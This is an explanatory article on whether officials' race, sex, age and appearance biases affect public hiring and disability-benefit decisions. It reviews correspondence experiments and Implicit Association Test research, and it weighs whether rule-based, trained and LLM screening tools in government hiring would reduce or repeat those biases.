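# Human bias in public hiring and benefits decisions, and whether algorithmic screening can remove it

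## What are the decisions, the biases and the screening systems in question?

Public officials decide who gets a government job and who gets a disability payment, a pension or help with the rent. An applicant's race, sex, age or looks can influence those decisions, even where the law forbids it and the official does not intend it. Agencies now use screening algorithms for part of this work. These systems score, rank or flag applicants or claims, either before a human decides or instead of a human decision. People disagree about whether they remove officials' bias or build it in, and the answer depends on the decision, the bias and the system.

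### A job application

A hypothetical applicant seeks a post as a contract specialist at the US Department of the Interior. The post belongs to the competitive service, the jobs that federal agencies fill by open competition. About 1.2 million people held such jobs in September 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025). Before anyone applies, agency staff analyse the job, list the skills it needs and write the announcement, so they have already exercised some discretion (room to decide by judgement).

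Once applications close, the human resources office checks eligibility, which depends mostly on citizenship and age and requires little judgment. It then checks qualifications, meaning education and experience, and assesses the candidates. The agency chooses the assessment, which may be a written test, a work sample or a structured interview, and sets the cut score, the lowest mark that sends a candidate on to the hiring official. Agencies have the most discretion after that point. Each decides how many candidates to interview and how many times, what to ask them, and on what grounds to make the final choice, within limits such as the preference for veterans.

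Agencies can use software at almost all of these points. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, urged departments to use AI throughout the hiring process. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, its director, Kupor (2026), lists drafting interview questions, screening résumés against the minimum qualifications, writing "match rationales" for candidates, scoring and ranking them, and checking the file before an offer. A week later CBS News' *AI interviews rolling out for some federal government hires, sources say* reported that officials would test AI interviews on applicants to the Tech Force, which recruits private-sector technologists for two-year posts. Speed is a large part of the motive. According to OPM's *Hey Siri Hire a Federal Employee*, the average federal hire takes 87 days.

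Federal policy classes an AI output as high-impact if it is a "principal basis" for a hiring decision. The agency must then test the tool before using it and monitor it, or obtain a waiver. In Kupor's view, a tool generally stays out of that category if an official reads the underlying record and reaches an independent conclusion, but not if the official simply approves the output. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) that a tool can strongly influence the outcome without being subject to the safeguards.

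### A benefit claim

Suppose a 54-year-old warehouse worker with a damaged back claims disability payments under Supplemental Security Income, a US programme for people with little income. Under the Social Security Administration's *Evaluation of Disability*, the official follows five steps in a fixed order and stops as soon as one settles the case.

1. If the claimant is doing "substantial gainful activity", the claim fails, whatever the medical condition.
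2. If the claimant has no severe impairment that lasts long enough, the claim fails.
3. If the impairment appears on an official list, or equals one that does, and lasts long enough, the claim succeeds.
4. If the claimant can still do their past work, the claim fails.
5. If the claimant could adjust to other work, given their age, education and experience, the claim fails. Otherwise it succeeds.

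Step one comes close to a fixed rule. The later steps call for judgement about whether back pain "significantly" limits basic work, whether an unlisted condition is as severe as a listed one, and how long the claimant can stand or sit. Between steps three and four, the official decides what the claimant can still do and uses that finding at both remaining steps, so a biased view of the claimant's pain can distort both.

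Age is an explicit factor at step five, so an official who treats a claimant of 54 differently from one of 30 may be applying the law correctly. Race and sex are not factors in any of the five steps. Whether two cases count as alike therefore depends partly on the law, and the legally relevant factors differ from one decision to the next.

An algorithm could check earnings at step one, extract medical evidence from the file, compare it with the list, or flag a claim for closer review. The Department of Veterans Affairs already uses an automated tool to speed up its own claims reviews. Employees told Hogan (2026), in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar*, that the tool's mistakes can delay or deny benefits. Department officials told Robles (2026), in *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, that AI will not replace human processors. Mistakes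 alone are not bias, because a tool that missed one page in twenty of everybody's file would harm many veterans without treating any group worse than another.

### Unequal outcomes and unequal treatment

A disparity is a difference in outcomes between groups, while discrimination means treating similar cases differently. Either can occur without the other.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job that requires a licence, which 60 of the men and 40 of the women hold. The official invites half the licence holders of each sex, 30 men and 20 women. The invitation rates for men and women differ by ten percentage points, although the official treated licence holders of both sexes alike. If instead 40 men and 60 women hold the licence and the official invites 20 of each, the overall rates are equal, but the official has invited half of the qualified men and only a third of the qualified women.

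Hiring records alone seldom show which of these situations an agency is in. Bertrand and Duflo (2016) give the main reason in *Field Experiments on Discrimination*. The researcher never sees everything the employer saw, so an unexplained gap may reflect a relevant fact missing from the data. Adding more facts to the analysis can also hide discrimination. For example, if discrimination kept women out of the course that leads to the licence, comparing only licence holders would miss it.

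The distinction also matters in United States law, where a practice can create "disparate impact" liability because of its unequal results. In 2026 OPM removed references to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures from its hiring regulations, after a Justice Department opinion of 9 June concluded that the guidelines used disparate impact liability to encourage race-conscious decisions unlawfully.

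### Dislike, guesswork and implicit bias

Some decision-makers dislike a group and will accept a loss to avoid its members, which economists call taste-based discrimination. In Gary Becker's 1957 model, an employer who rejects good workers out of dislike earns less and, under perfect competition, would go out of business. A public agency has no competitors to drive it out, so this check, already weak in real markets, is absent.

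Others discriminate without any dislike. An employer who knows little about an applicant may rely on beliefs about the average member of the applicant's group, which is called statistical discrimination. Even if those beliefs are accurate, a capable person from the lower-rated group still loses to an equally capable person from the other group.

Implicit bias is unequal treatment by group that the person deciding does not intend or does not notice at the time. Psychologists try to detect the associations behind it with measures of response speed, such as the Implicit Association Test. According to Bertrand and Duflo, implicit biases are more likely to drive behaviour when the case is ambiguous, time is short, or the person deciding is overloaded or inattentive. A human resources officer with 300 résumés to read by Friday faces most of these conditions.

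The three overlap in practice. An employer who feels uneasy about a group may never gather the information that would correct a bad guess about it. Bartoš and colleagues found something like this in experiments that Bertrand and Duflo single out for praise. They sent employers and landlords in the Czech Republic, and employers in Germany, applications with links to a résumé or a personal website, and tracked who clicked. Employers put more effort into reading the résumés of majority applicants, while landlords looked harder at minority applicants. Their explanation is that employers want the few best candidates and focus on where they expect to find them, while landlords accept most people and look for the few to refuse. Benefit offices that approve most claims and look for the bad ones resemble the landlords, though nobody ran the experiment there.

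### How a correspondence experiment isolates unequal treatment

When records cannot show whether officials treat similar applicants alike, researchers can run a correspondence experiment. They write matched fictitious applications, randomly assign them names or other signals that suggest different groups, and count the replies. Because the names are assigned at random, the applications do not otherwise differ on average. An older method sent trained actors to apply in person, but no two actors are identical, and the actors knew what the study was looking for. Written applications avoid both problems. In the best-known example, from 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 résumés under names like Emily Walsh and Lakisha Washington. The white-sounding names drew 50 percent more callbacks than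 the Black-sounding ones.

In an invented example, researchers send two matched applications to each of 100 employers, one with a majority name and one with a minority name. The majority applicants get 30 callbacks and the minority applicants get 24. The callback gap is 6 percentage points, and the ratio is 30/24, or 1.25.

A gap in callbacks may reflect discrimination or chance. Suppose 100 employers each receive a pair of applications, one from a majority applicant and one from a minority applicant. Of these employers, 20 call both applicants, 10 call only the majority one, 4 call only the minority one, and 66 call neither. Only the 14 employers that call one applicant and not the other provide evidence of preference. A fair coin tossed 14 times splits at least as unevenly as 10 to 4 about 18 percent of the time, so this result could easily be chance. With 1,000 pairs in the same proportions,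 the split would be 100 to 40, and chance would no longer be a serious explanation. This is why these studies use thousands of applications, and why they support conclusions about a set of employers but rarely about any single one.

The method has blind spots:

- It stops at the callback. A fictitious person cannot attend an interview, get an offer or earn a promotion, and in federal hiring the widest discretion comes after referral.
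- The 66 employers who called nobody are hard to read. They may have ranked the two applicants quite differently and found both wanting.
- It measures average treatment across the employers that the researchers picked. Real applicants may steer away from hostile ones.
- A name can suggest more than race, for instance the parents' social class.
- A disability claim rests on medical evidence, which an invented claimant does not have.

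Researchers also can't tell from a callback gap alone what causes it. To find out, they have given employers more information about applicants, reasoning that a gap caused by guesswork should then shrink. The results conflict. In a German study by Kaas and Manger, applicants with German names got 1.29 times as many callbacks as those with Turkish names, but the difference disappeared when applications included a reference letter. In Boston and Chicago, better résumés widened the racial gap.

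James Heckman and Peter Siegelman found that the same employers could favour opposite groups in two experiments that differ only in the quality of the résumés. Suppose employers believe that two groups are equally able on average but that one is more varied. If the résumés are weak, only applicants with exceptional strengths not shown on the résumé would meet the hiring standard, and employers would favour the varied group because they expect it to have more of them. If the résumés are strong, only unusually poor applicants would fall short, and employers would favour the other group because they expect the varied group to have more of those too. David Neumark later showed that researchers can correct for this, under some assumptions, by varying résumé quality within one experiment.

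### Three kinds of screening algorithm

The simplest kind of screening system is a set of fixed rules. People write the conditions and a computer applies them, for example by marking non-citizens as ineligible or by not referring applicants who score below 70 on a test. Such a system treats everyone who meets a condition the same. It can still produce a large disparity if the conditions people chose exclude some groups more than others.

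The second kind is a model trained on past cases. An agency might have 10,000 old applications, each recorded with features and a label. Features are the facts the model may use, such as years of experience, degree, test result and gaps in employment. The label is the past outcome the model is meant to predict, in this case whether an official invited the applicant. Training adjusts the weight on each feature until the predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. The model then turns the features of a new application into a score, say 0.62, which estimates the chance that an official would have invited this person. The agency sets the threshold for going forward, so this applicant would pass at a threshold of 0.60 but not at 0.65.

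That score estimates the label, which people chose, and does not measure merit. They could have used the supervisor's rating after a year in the job, which is closer to what the agency wants to know but exists only for people it hired. In a benefits office, the label might be "an investigator found an overpayment", and the threshold might reflect how many files the investigators can open in a month. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases another, and most measures of fairness compare such mistakes across groups.

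The third kind is a large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text, which staff instruct in ordinary words to read an application and judge it against the job's criteria. The agency doesn't have to supply any past cases, so there is no agency-chosen label to inspect. The model receives the whole application rather than a short list of features, including the applicant's name, school and hobbies unless somebody removes them. It may return a score, a ranking or a paragraph of reasons, and the threshold may be just the word "recommended". An LLM is well suited to producing the summaries and match rationales on Kupor's list.

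Kupor asks that each score be traceable to the agency's adopted rating plan and the applicant's own answers, so that an official can check how the score was reached. This is easy with fixed rules but harder with a trained model that has thousands of weights, or with an LLM, whose stated reasons may not be what produced the score.

### Two claims, and the comparison both of them need

The popular claim that handing a decision to a machine removes bias, because machines have no prejudices, is partly right. Software does not dislike anybody, and it processes the three-hundredth résumé the same way as the first. But dislike is only one source of discrimination. A trained model predicts from averages by design, and where its features carry information about group membership, some of those averages will be group averages.

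The rival claim is that a machine trained on biased records repeats the bias. This claim is also plausible for a model trained to predict past official decisions. It does not apply in the same way to a model trained to predict something else, or to a fixed rule, which has no training records.

Neither claim means much without a comparison. Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, wrote in a post quoted by FedScoop that adding AI to human judgement "leads to better outcomes". He did not specify in that sentence which officials he was comparing this with, or how they worked. He was writing about the quality of hiring, not bias, but claims about bias need the same detail. A system with a callback gap of 3 points discriminates, but it also halves the discrimination if it replaces officials whose gap was 6 points. Where officials make the final decision, the fair test compares officials who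 use the tool with officials who do not.

Here too, an average can hide differences between officials. Suppose two officials split an office's work equally. One invites 27 of every 100 majority applicants and 27 of every 100 equally qualified minority applicants. The other invites 33 of every 100 majority applicants and 21 of every 100 minority applicants. The office therefore invites 30 of every 100 majority applicants and 24 of every 100 minority applicants. A model that reproduced these averages exactly would leave the office's overall gap unchanged. Minority applicants who would have met the biased official would be 3 percentage points more likely to be invited, and those who would have met the fair one would be 3 points less likely.

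## Do these biases work below awareness?

Officials in the same office can differ widely in how they treat minority applicants, and some who discriminate sincerely believe that they do not. The Implicit Association Test (IAT), introduced in 1998, seemed like a way to identify these officials because it infers what people associate with a group from how fast they sort words, not from what they admit. People often claim both that an official's score predicts how the official will decide and that the official does not know what the score would show. There is some evidence for the first claim but little for the second, although people may still fail to notice a bias when they act on it.

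### What the test measures

Swedish recruiters took a version of the test that compares Swedish with Arab-Muslim men, which Rooth (2010) describes in *Automatic Associations and Discrimination in Hiring*. Slightly simplified, it runs like this:

1. Names appear one at a time on a screen. The recruiter presses one key for Swedish names and another for Arab-Muslim names, as fast as possible.
2. Words replace the names. One key is for words about productive workers, such as "efficient", and the other for words like "lazy".
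3. Names and words now appear in turn and share the two keys. Swedish names go with the productive words and Arab-Muslim names with the unproductive ones.
4. The pairing switches, so that Arab-Muslim names share a key with the productive words.

A recruiter who links Swedes with productivity will be faster and make fewer mistakes in step 3 than in step 4. Because response times vary more for some people than for others, psychologists divide the difference in average response time by the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the person's response times across both steps. The result is the D score. If a recruiter averages 700 milliseconds in step 3 and 850 in step 4, with a standard deviation of 300, the D score is 150/300, or 0.5. By convention, a score below 0.15 counts as no association, 0.15 to 0.35 as slight, 0.35 to 0.65 as moderate and anything higher as strong.

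The score is relative, so someone who thinks well of both groups but better of Swedes can score the same as someone who thinks badly of Arab-Muslim men. In the test's favour, people find it hard to fake, even when researchers ask them to try.

A person's score is not very stable, however. Rooth cites a correlation of more than 0.5 between people's scores on different occasions, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If the correlation were exactly 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, a third of the people who scored above the median the first time would score below it the second time. An agency that labelled its officials biased or unbiased after one test would mislabel many of them.

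### Do the scores predict behaviour?

Researchers have several times pooled studies comparing IAT scores with behaviour, and the estimated correlations have fallen. *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues, 2009) combined 122 research reports on topics from discrimination to consumer choices. The average correlation with behaviour was .274 for the IAT and .361 for self-reports, in which people state their attitudes. For behaviour between Black and white people, the IAT had the higher correlation, at .236 compared with .117 for self-reports. This made the test attractive to discrimination researchers, since many people watch what they say about race.

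Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting ethnic and racial discrimination*, then redid the analysis for race and ethnicity with more studies and corrected what they regarded as errors in the earlier data, including a result based on fabricated data. The average correlation for the IAT was .15 for race and .12 for ethnicity, much like the .10 and .15 for self-reports. The IAT was best at predicting brain activity, at .42. It was worst, at .07, at predicting subtle and mostly nonverbal behaviour, where one might expect a bias that people cannot control to show most.

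*Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018) is the largest of the three reviews, and its team includes two of the test's inventors. Across 217 reports and 36,071 participants, IAT scores correlated with intergroup behavior at about .10 on average, and at .09 in real-world settings. After the team adjusted for measurement error and for the overlap between the IAT and self-reports, the IAT made a separate contribution of .14 to predicting behavior, and self-reports made one of .11.

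Kurdi and colleagues expected correlations in this field to vary widely around the average, from -.14 to .32. Some of that variation reflects poor studies. The median sample was 40 people, too few to reliably detect a correlation below .43. Thirteen results from studies with several good design features averaged .37, while six from studies without them averaged .02. The higher figure may be closer to what the test can do under good conditions, but it is based on few results.

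A correlation of .10 gives little information about any one official. If scores and discrimination both follow a bell curve, about 53 of every 100 officials in the upper half of IAT scores will also be in the more discriminatory half, compared with 47 of every 100 in the lower half. At a correlation of .37, the figures are 62 and 38, so an IAT score would still be a poor basis for taking anyone off a hiring panel.

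Both sides accept that the correlations are small but disagree about what follows. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015) argued that a small effect matters when it applies to many people, or to the same person repeatedly. Oswald's team replied in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (2015) that IAT scores "are not good predictors" of discrimination under any of the methods the two sides had used. Both can be right, because a measure can be useless for identifying which individuals will discriminate and still reflect something that slightly shifts thousands of decisions.

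Neither position is an estimate of how much officials discriminate in total. If every official in an agency marked down minority applicants by the same amount, no test could predict who discriminated more, so test scores would not correlate with discrimination even though every official was biased. Correspondence experiments measure the total, while the IAT can at best help explain which officials contribute more to it.

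A correlation also does not show that the association in someone's head caused the behaviour. Krosnick, Stark and Scott's 2024 review, *Implicit Bias and Discrimination*, found substantial evidence that the two are related but concluded that claims of causation "are not currently supported". The behaviour could even cause the association. An official who has turned down a group's applicants for years, for whatever reason, may come to associate the group with failure.

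A newer dispute is about what the test measures. Axt and colleagues reported in 2025 that IAT scores measure racial bias, predict behaviour such as trusting a partner with money, and are distinct from self-reports. Replication Index's blog post *Willful Incompetence* (2025) objects that similar tests can agree because they involve similar tasks. If two tests both reward quick switching between keys, people who are good at switching will get similar scores on both, so the agreement isn't evidence of a hidden attitude.

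### Recruiters and committees making real decisions

Most of these studies took place in laboratories, often with students. An early hiring exercise by Ziegert and Hanges (2005) found that implicit attitudes predicted discrimination when the organisation's climate favoured it. *Strong Claims and Weak Evidence* (2009), a critical reanalysis of the data, found that adding the IAT scores barely improved the predictions and that the result depended on statistical choices. Three later projects tested people who had made real personnel decisions.

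Rooth built on two correspondence experiments he had run with Magnus Carlsson in Stockholm and Gothenburg. They had sent pairs of applications, one with a Swedish man's name and one with an Arab-Muslim man's name, to 1,552 job advertisements and later to another 1,314. The jobs included nursing, teaching, sales and driving. The callback gap was 9 percentage points in the first experiment and 17 in the second. Months later, Rooth's team traced the recruiters who had chosen whom to interview and asked them to take an IAT, without telling them about the fictitious applications. The test was completed by 193 of the 729 recruiters approached from the first experiment and 158 of the 811 from the second.

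In both groups, a recruiter whose score was one standard deviation higher was about 5 percentage points less likely to call the Arab-Muslim applicant. The score made almost no difference to the Swedish applicant's chances of a call. The result in the first group is fairly unlikely to be due to chance, but the result in the second was statistically significant only at the weaker 10 percent level.

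Rooth concludes that some recruiters discriminate implicitly who would not do so explicitly. His data support the claim that they discriminate implicitly better than the claim that they would not do so explicitly, because recruiters were aware of much of their bias. Just over half of the recruiters in the first group, and a third in the second, said openly that they preferred to hire Swedish men. In the second group, this stated preference seemed at least as important as the IAT score. When Rooth analyzed the two together, a stronger stated preference was associated with a 7-point drop in callbacks for Arab-Muslim applicants, compared with 6 points for the IAT, but the 7-point estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. When he instead divided recruiters into those who stated a preference and those who did not, the preference did predict callbacks.

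In *The role of automatic obesity stereotypes in real hiring discrimination*, Agerström and Rooth (2011) used the same design for body weight. They attached a photograph of a normal-weight or an obese applicant to otherwise matched applications for 985 Swedish jobs. The callback rate was 6 percentage points lower for obese men and 8 points lower for obese women. Later, 153 of the hiring managers took an IAT that paired body weight with work performance. When a manager's score was one standard deviation higher, the obese applicant's chance of a callback was about 8 points lower. The managers' stated preferences did not reliably predict whom they had called.

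This is better evidence that the test picks up something self-reports miss. No Swedish discrimination law then covered weight, so managers had less reason to hide a preference about it, and more than half admitted one. To check whether the small share who took part were unusual, the researchers offered a random selection of managers 300 kronor, about 40 dollars at the time. The payment brought in many more managers, and their scores were no different from those of unpaid participants. Still, like Rooth's recruiters, the managers took the test after making their decisions, so neither project can rule out the reverse causation that Krosnick and colleagues describe.

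The third project, *Committees with implicit biases promote fewer women* (Régner, Thinus-Blanc and colleagues, 2019), studied a public employer. It followed the 40 committees that award elite research positions at France's national research agency, in fields from particle physics to political science. In the first year, the agency told the committees that researchers were studying possible bias against women. Soon after the decisions, 414 members took an IAT that paired men and women with science and the liberal arts, and answered questions about why women are scarce in science. A year later, the same committees chose again without any reminder of the study.

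After allowing for who had applied, the researchers found that the committees as a group favoured neither sex in either year. A committee's average IAT score predicted its choices only when the researchers also took its members' stated beliefs into account. Among committees that doubted that discrimination and family duties hold women back, those with stronger implicit associations selected fewer women in the second year, relative to the first. Among committees that believed in such barriers, the scores were unrelated to the committees' choices.

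This result is fragile. Régner and colleagues acknowledge that, with about 40 committees, their study had little power to detect a combined effect of this kind. They also did not assign the beliefs at random. They measured the committees' choices in four ways, and the effect appeared in all four when they adjusted for the first year's decisions, but in only one when they did not. If the finding holds up, it also shows how little of the process needs to be unconscious, since an opinion that committee members held openly protected the women.

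### What people know about their own bias

A person can be unaware of where an association came from, of having it, or of its effect on what they do. Bertram Gawronski and colleagues distinguished these three kinds of unawareness in 2006, and the distinction clears up much of the argument over the word "unconscious".

There is fairly clear evidence that people know what they associate. In 2014 Adam Hahn and colleagues asked students to predict their results on five IATs about different social groups before taking them. The students predicted their own patterns of scores well, and better than they could have by guessing from how people in general respond. In 2023 Adam Morris and Benedek Kurdi again found accurate predictions, across a much wider range of topics and people. In *The Great Implicit Bias Bamboozle* (2025), the psychologist Michael Inzlicht asks how unconscious a bias can be if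 people can guess what the test will reveal. Defenders of the research now tend to be cautious about calling these biases unconscious. Greenwald and Lai (2019), in *Implicit Social Cognition*, write that attitudes and stereotypes guide people who "may lack awareness" of them.

This seems to conflict with another finding, that IAT scores and stated attitudes are only weakly related. Among Rooth's recruiters the correlations ran from .05 to .23. One explanation is that people asked to predict their results on a test of quick reactions report their gut feeling, while people asked what they think of a group may report the view they hold after reflection, having rejected the gut feeling as unfair. Rooth points out that such a considered answer is sincere. On this account, a recruiter with a high IAT score and a favourable stated attitude is aware of both the gut feeling and the considered view,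 but endorses only the considered view.

People may be much worse at noticing how bias affects a decision. In experiments that Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen published in 2005, participants judged a man or a woman for jobs such as police chief. The candidates had different strengths, such as street experience or formal education. Participants correctly saw who had which strength, but they decided that the job required whatever strengths the candidate of the preferred sex had. When they had to commit to the criteria before learning the candidate's sex, the discrimination disappeared. Bertrand and Duflo cite this work as a sign that unconscious bias can shape the formula an employer uses to judge productivity.

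### Defining the bias by what people do

Findings like these led Gawronski, Alison Ledgerwood and Paul Eastwick to propose in 2022 that researchers stop treating a score on an implicit measure as implicit bias. They would reserve the term for unequal treatment that the person deciding does not notice, and they describe two ways this can happen.

Biased interpretation occurs when the evidence is ambiguous. For example, an interviewer may hear a man and a woman give the same forceful answer and see leadership in the man but aggression in the woman. The interviewer sincerely reports what they heard, but the candidate's gender has already affected how they interpreted it.

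Biased weighting occurs when the evidence is clear but mixed. Suppose one candidate scores 8 out of 10 for education and 5 for experience, and another scores 5 and 8. An official who gives education 60 percent of the weight rates them 6.8 and 6.2, while one who gives experience 60 percent reverses the ratings. If the candidates are a man and a woman, an official who gives more weight to whichever qualification the man has more of will choose him every time. The official can cite a legitimate reason in each file, and only a comparison across many files would reveal the pattern.

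This definition suits the study of public decisions better than the IAT does, because it is based on how officials treat people. But it also makes unawareness harder to prove. To call a callback gap implicit bias, researchers must also show that the official did not notice treating applicants differently, and correspondence experiments do not measure this.

### Why haste, overload and ambiguity should make it worse

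The usual explanation is that people form a first reaction quickly and with little effort, whereas checking and correcting it takes time and attention. An official who is rushed or tired has less of both. Several Swedish recruiters told Rooth that they instantly get a "feeling" about an application. Ambiguity leaves room for bias in a different way, because officials have to use their own judgment when the file doesn't settle the matter. When it does, a biased official and a fair one will reach the same answer.

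The meta-analytic evidence supports only part of this account. If automatic associations take over when control fails, IAT scores should predict behaviour best where people have least control over it, but Kurdi and colleagues found no such pattern. They did find that self-reported attitudes correlated more strongly with the most controllable behaviour (about .16) than with the least controllable (about .01). Loss of control may therefore weaken the influence of people's considered views without strengthening the influence of their automatic associations. These comparisons are also between different kinds of behaviour in different studies, which is a weaker test than giving the same officials the same files with and without a deadline.

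The case about ambiguity is stronger, because Uhlmann and Cohen eliminated the discrimination by making people choose their criteria in advance. Rooth similarly recommends that employers have recruiters rate every applicant on several predetermined, job-related points and give reasons for their choice. Speed and vagueness matter for software too, because a model trained on hasty choices can learn the bias in them.

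### Does training help?

In unconscious bias training, staff typically learn about implicit associations, often take an IAT, and are given ways to counter the associations the test finds. The premise is that changing an association, or knowing about it, will change decisions.

Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019) tested the first half of that assumption in *A meta-analysis of procedures to change implicit measures*, which covered 492 studies and more than 87,000 participants. The procedures ranged from practising new associations to setting people the goal of being fair. Some changed scores on implicit measures, though usually by less than a third of a standard deviation, and behaviour barely changed. Where both changed, the change in scores did not account for the change in behaviour, as one would expect if the associations are not an important cause. Most of the studies used a single short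 session, similar to the brief courses that many employers buy, and measured immediate effects, so they are weaker evidence about long programmes.

Knowing about bias may help in another way, as Régner's study of committees suggests, but an observed difference between committees is weaker evidence than a trial of training would be.

In December 2020 the British government announced that it would phase out unconscious bias training in the civil service and encouraged other public employers to do the same. It based the decision on a review by the Behavioural Insights Team, a research company that began as a government unit. The review found no evidence that the training changed behaviour in the long term or improved the representation of women and minorities, and it found signs that such training can backfire. Few employers had measured what their staff did afterwards, so the lack of evidence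 does not prove that the training failed. But the government had been paying for the courses on the assumption that they worked. Ministers said that the civil service would instead build inclusion into its ordinary training for staff and managers.

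## How much discrimination is there in public hiring?

Employers overall discriminate heavily against several groups when deciding whom to call back. Public employers appear to discriminate less, but only a few small experiments have tested them, and none went as far as the interview.

### Hiring in general

*The State of Hiring Discrimination* (Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert, 2021) gives the broadest estimate. It pools 306 correspondence experiments, published between 2005 and 2020, that together sent employers more than 900,000 fictitious applications. For each experiment, the paper divides the share of minority applicants who got a positive reply by the share of comparable majority applicants who did. A ratio below 1 means that minority applicants were less likely to get a positive reply.

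| Applicants compared with their counterparts | Pooled ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled | 0.56 | 0.35 to 0.90 |
| Disadvantaged by age, mostly older | 0.60 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Less physically attractive | 0.63 | 0.47 to 0.84 |
| Ethnic or racial minority | 0.66 | 0.63 to 0.70 |
| Women, with outlying results removed | 1.07 | 1.02 to 1.11 |

A ratio of 0.66 means that if employers call back 30 of every 100 majority applicants, they call back 20 of every 100 equally qualified minority applicants. The corresponding numbers are 18 for age and 19 for looks. Lippens and colleagues conclude that age and looks matter at least as much as ethnicity. The evidence is firmer for age, because the interval for looks is so wide that the true average penalty could be much smaller or much larger than the one for ethnicity.

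The averages combine very different results. Applicants with Arab, North African or Middle Eastern names had a ratio of 0.54, and Black applicants had one of 0.64. Older applicants did worse in Europe (0.52) than in the United States (0.69), even though those classed as "older" were younger in the European experiments (37 to 56) than in the American ones (50 to 66). Ethnic discrimination fell in the European experiments, with the ratio rising from about 0.56 in 2006 to 0.79 in 2020, but the American experiments show no such trend.

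The team found a small overall advantage for women only after it removed outliers, and that advantage seems to come from experiments before 2011. Individual employers can still favour one sex when the average ratio is near 1. The team expects the ratios in future experiments to range from 0.65 to 1.69. It also cites an American experiment with more than 80,000 applications, in which some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

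*Different Market, Same Treatment?* (Devos, Lippens and colleagues, 2026) extended the data to 2024 and used 2,928 results to compare hiring with rental housing. Racial and ethnic discrimination was about 15 percent greater in hiring, though the difference fell to 7 percent in a check for bias from small studies. Discrimination against people from poorer backgrounds was about 43 percent greater in housing. The team suggests that landlords worry about unpaid rent and treat class as a sign of it, while employers, colleagues and customers have to deal with a new employee in person, which leaves more room for prejudice. This explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it.

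The comparison suggests that how much people discriminate depends on what they are deciding and what they could lose. A public recruiter risks neither profits nor rent, so estimates for employers in general may not apply to public hiring. Neither meta-analysis separates public employers from private ones.

### Do public employers treat applicants more equally?

The most direct comparison comes from a French study, *When Correspondence Studies Fail to Detect Hiring Discrimination* (Cahuc, Carcillo and colleagues, 2019). In 2016 the researchers answered advertisements for cleaners, clerks and receptionists with applications from fictitious 20-year-old men. All the applicants were French citizens who had left school without a diploma and had been out of work for a year and a half. Each employer received one application from a man with a French name, such as Thomas Martin, and one from a man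 with a North African name, such as Yassine Benslimane.

Private employers called back 4.0 percent of the French applicants and 2.0 percent of the North African applicants. Public employers called back 5.0 and 4.9 percent, respectively. There was no clear gap in the public sector even in towns where the far-right National Front had done well in local elections.

These percentages represent very few callbacks, roughly 34 against 17 in the private sector and 37 against 36 in the public sector. The private gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the public result is compatible with anything from a gap of 2 points against North African applicants, as large as the private one, to 1.6 points in their favour. Chance alone would produce a difference this big between the two sectors' gaps about one time in ten. The French data alone therefore don't establish that public employers discriminate less,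 but Cahuc and colleagues also cite correspondence experiments in Britain and Norway that found less discrimination in the public sector.

To find out why the sectors might differ, the team surveyed 804 recruiters. It asked, for example, whether they would mind having a North African boss, and whether North Africans work as hard as French people with the same qualifications. More than three quarters gave at least one answer that the team counted as discriminatory, with no significant difference between the sectors. Recruiters passed only if they strongly rejected every negative statement about North Africans and strongly endorsed every favourable one. Such a strict test may hide differences in how strongly recruiters hold these views. Still, the survey gives no reason to think that public recruiters are less prejudiced.

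A second experiment tested only a public employer, the Flemish regional government in Belgium. Bert Leysen, Pieter-Paul Verhaeghe and Eva Derous sent 437 applications to 207 of its vacancies, varying the applicant's origin (Belgian, Moroccan or Polish), sex and health. They found no statistically significant discrimination by origin or health when recruiters screened CVs, according to a 2025 summary by BRISPO, a research group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. But male recruiters invited 62.9 percent of the men and 39.0 percent of the women.

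That is a ratio of 0.62 for women, worse than the pooled ratio for ethnic minorities. The researchers interpret it as male recruiters favouring men. It could also reflect the posts those recruiters were filling, since the sample was too small to test whether the bias differed between typically male and typically female jobs. By contrast, the French research committees described earlier favoured neither sex overall, and officials in an Australian public service trial slightly favoured women.

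The sample size also limits what the findings of no discrimination can show. If the applications had been split evenly between two kinds of candidate, and about half had led to an invitation, a gap would have needed to be roughly 9 percentage points to be statistically significant. The first of Rooth's Swedish experiments found an ethnic gap of that size. The Flemish experiment makes a very large ethnic gap unlikely, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

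BRISPO's summary recommends that Flemish administrators shift resources from combating hiring discrimination to attracting and keeping minority candidates. This goes further than the evidence allows, because the sample was small and the experiment ended when recruiters chose whom to invite to the next round.

### What happens after the callback

A few researchers have followed applications through to job offers by sending trained testers to interviews. *Evidence from Field Experiments in Hiring Shows Substantial Additional Racial Discrimination* (Quillian, Lee and Oliver, 2020) combined 12 such studies, covering more than 13,000 applications. Majority applicants received 53 percent more callbacks than comparable minority applicants, but 145 percent more job offers.

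Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply, and 100 minority applicants get an interview and 40 get an offer. At Quillian's rates, 153 majority applicants would get an interview and 98 would get an offer. Employers would make offers to 64 percent of the majority applicants they interviewed and 40 percent of the minority ones. Minority applicants face about as large a disadvantage after the callback as before it, and a correspondence experiment measures only the disadvantage before the callback.

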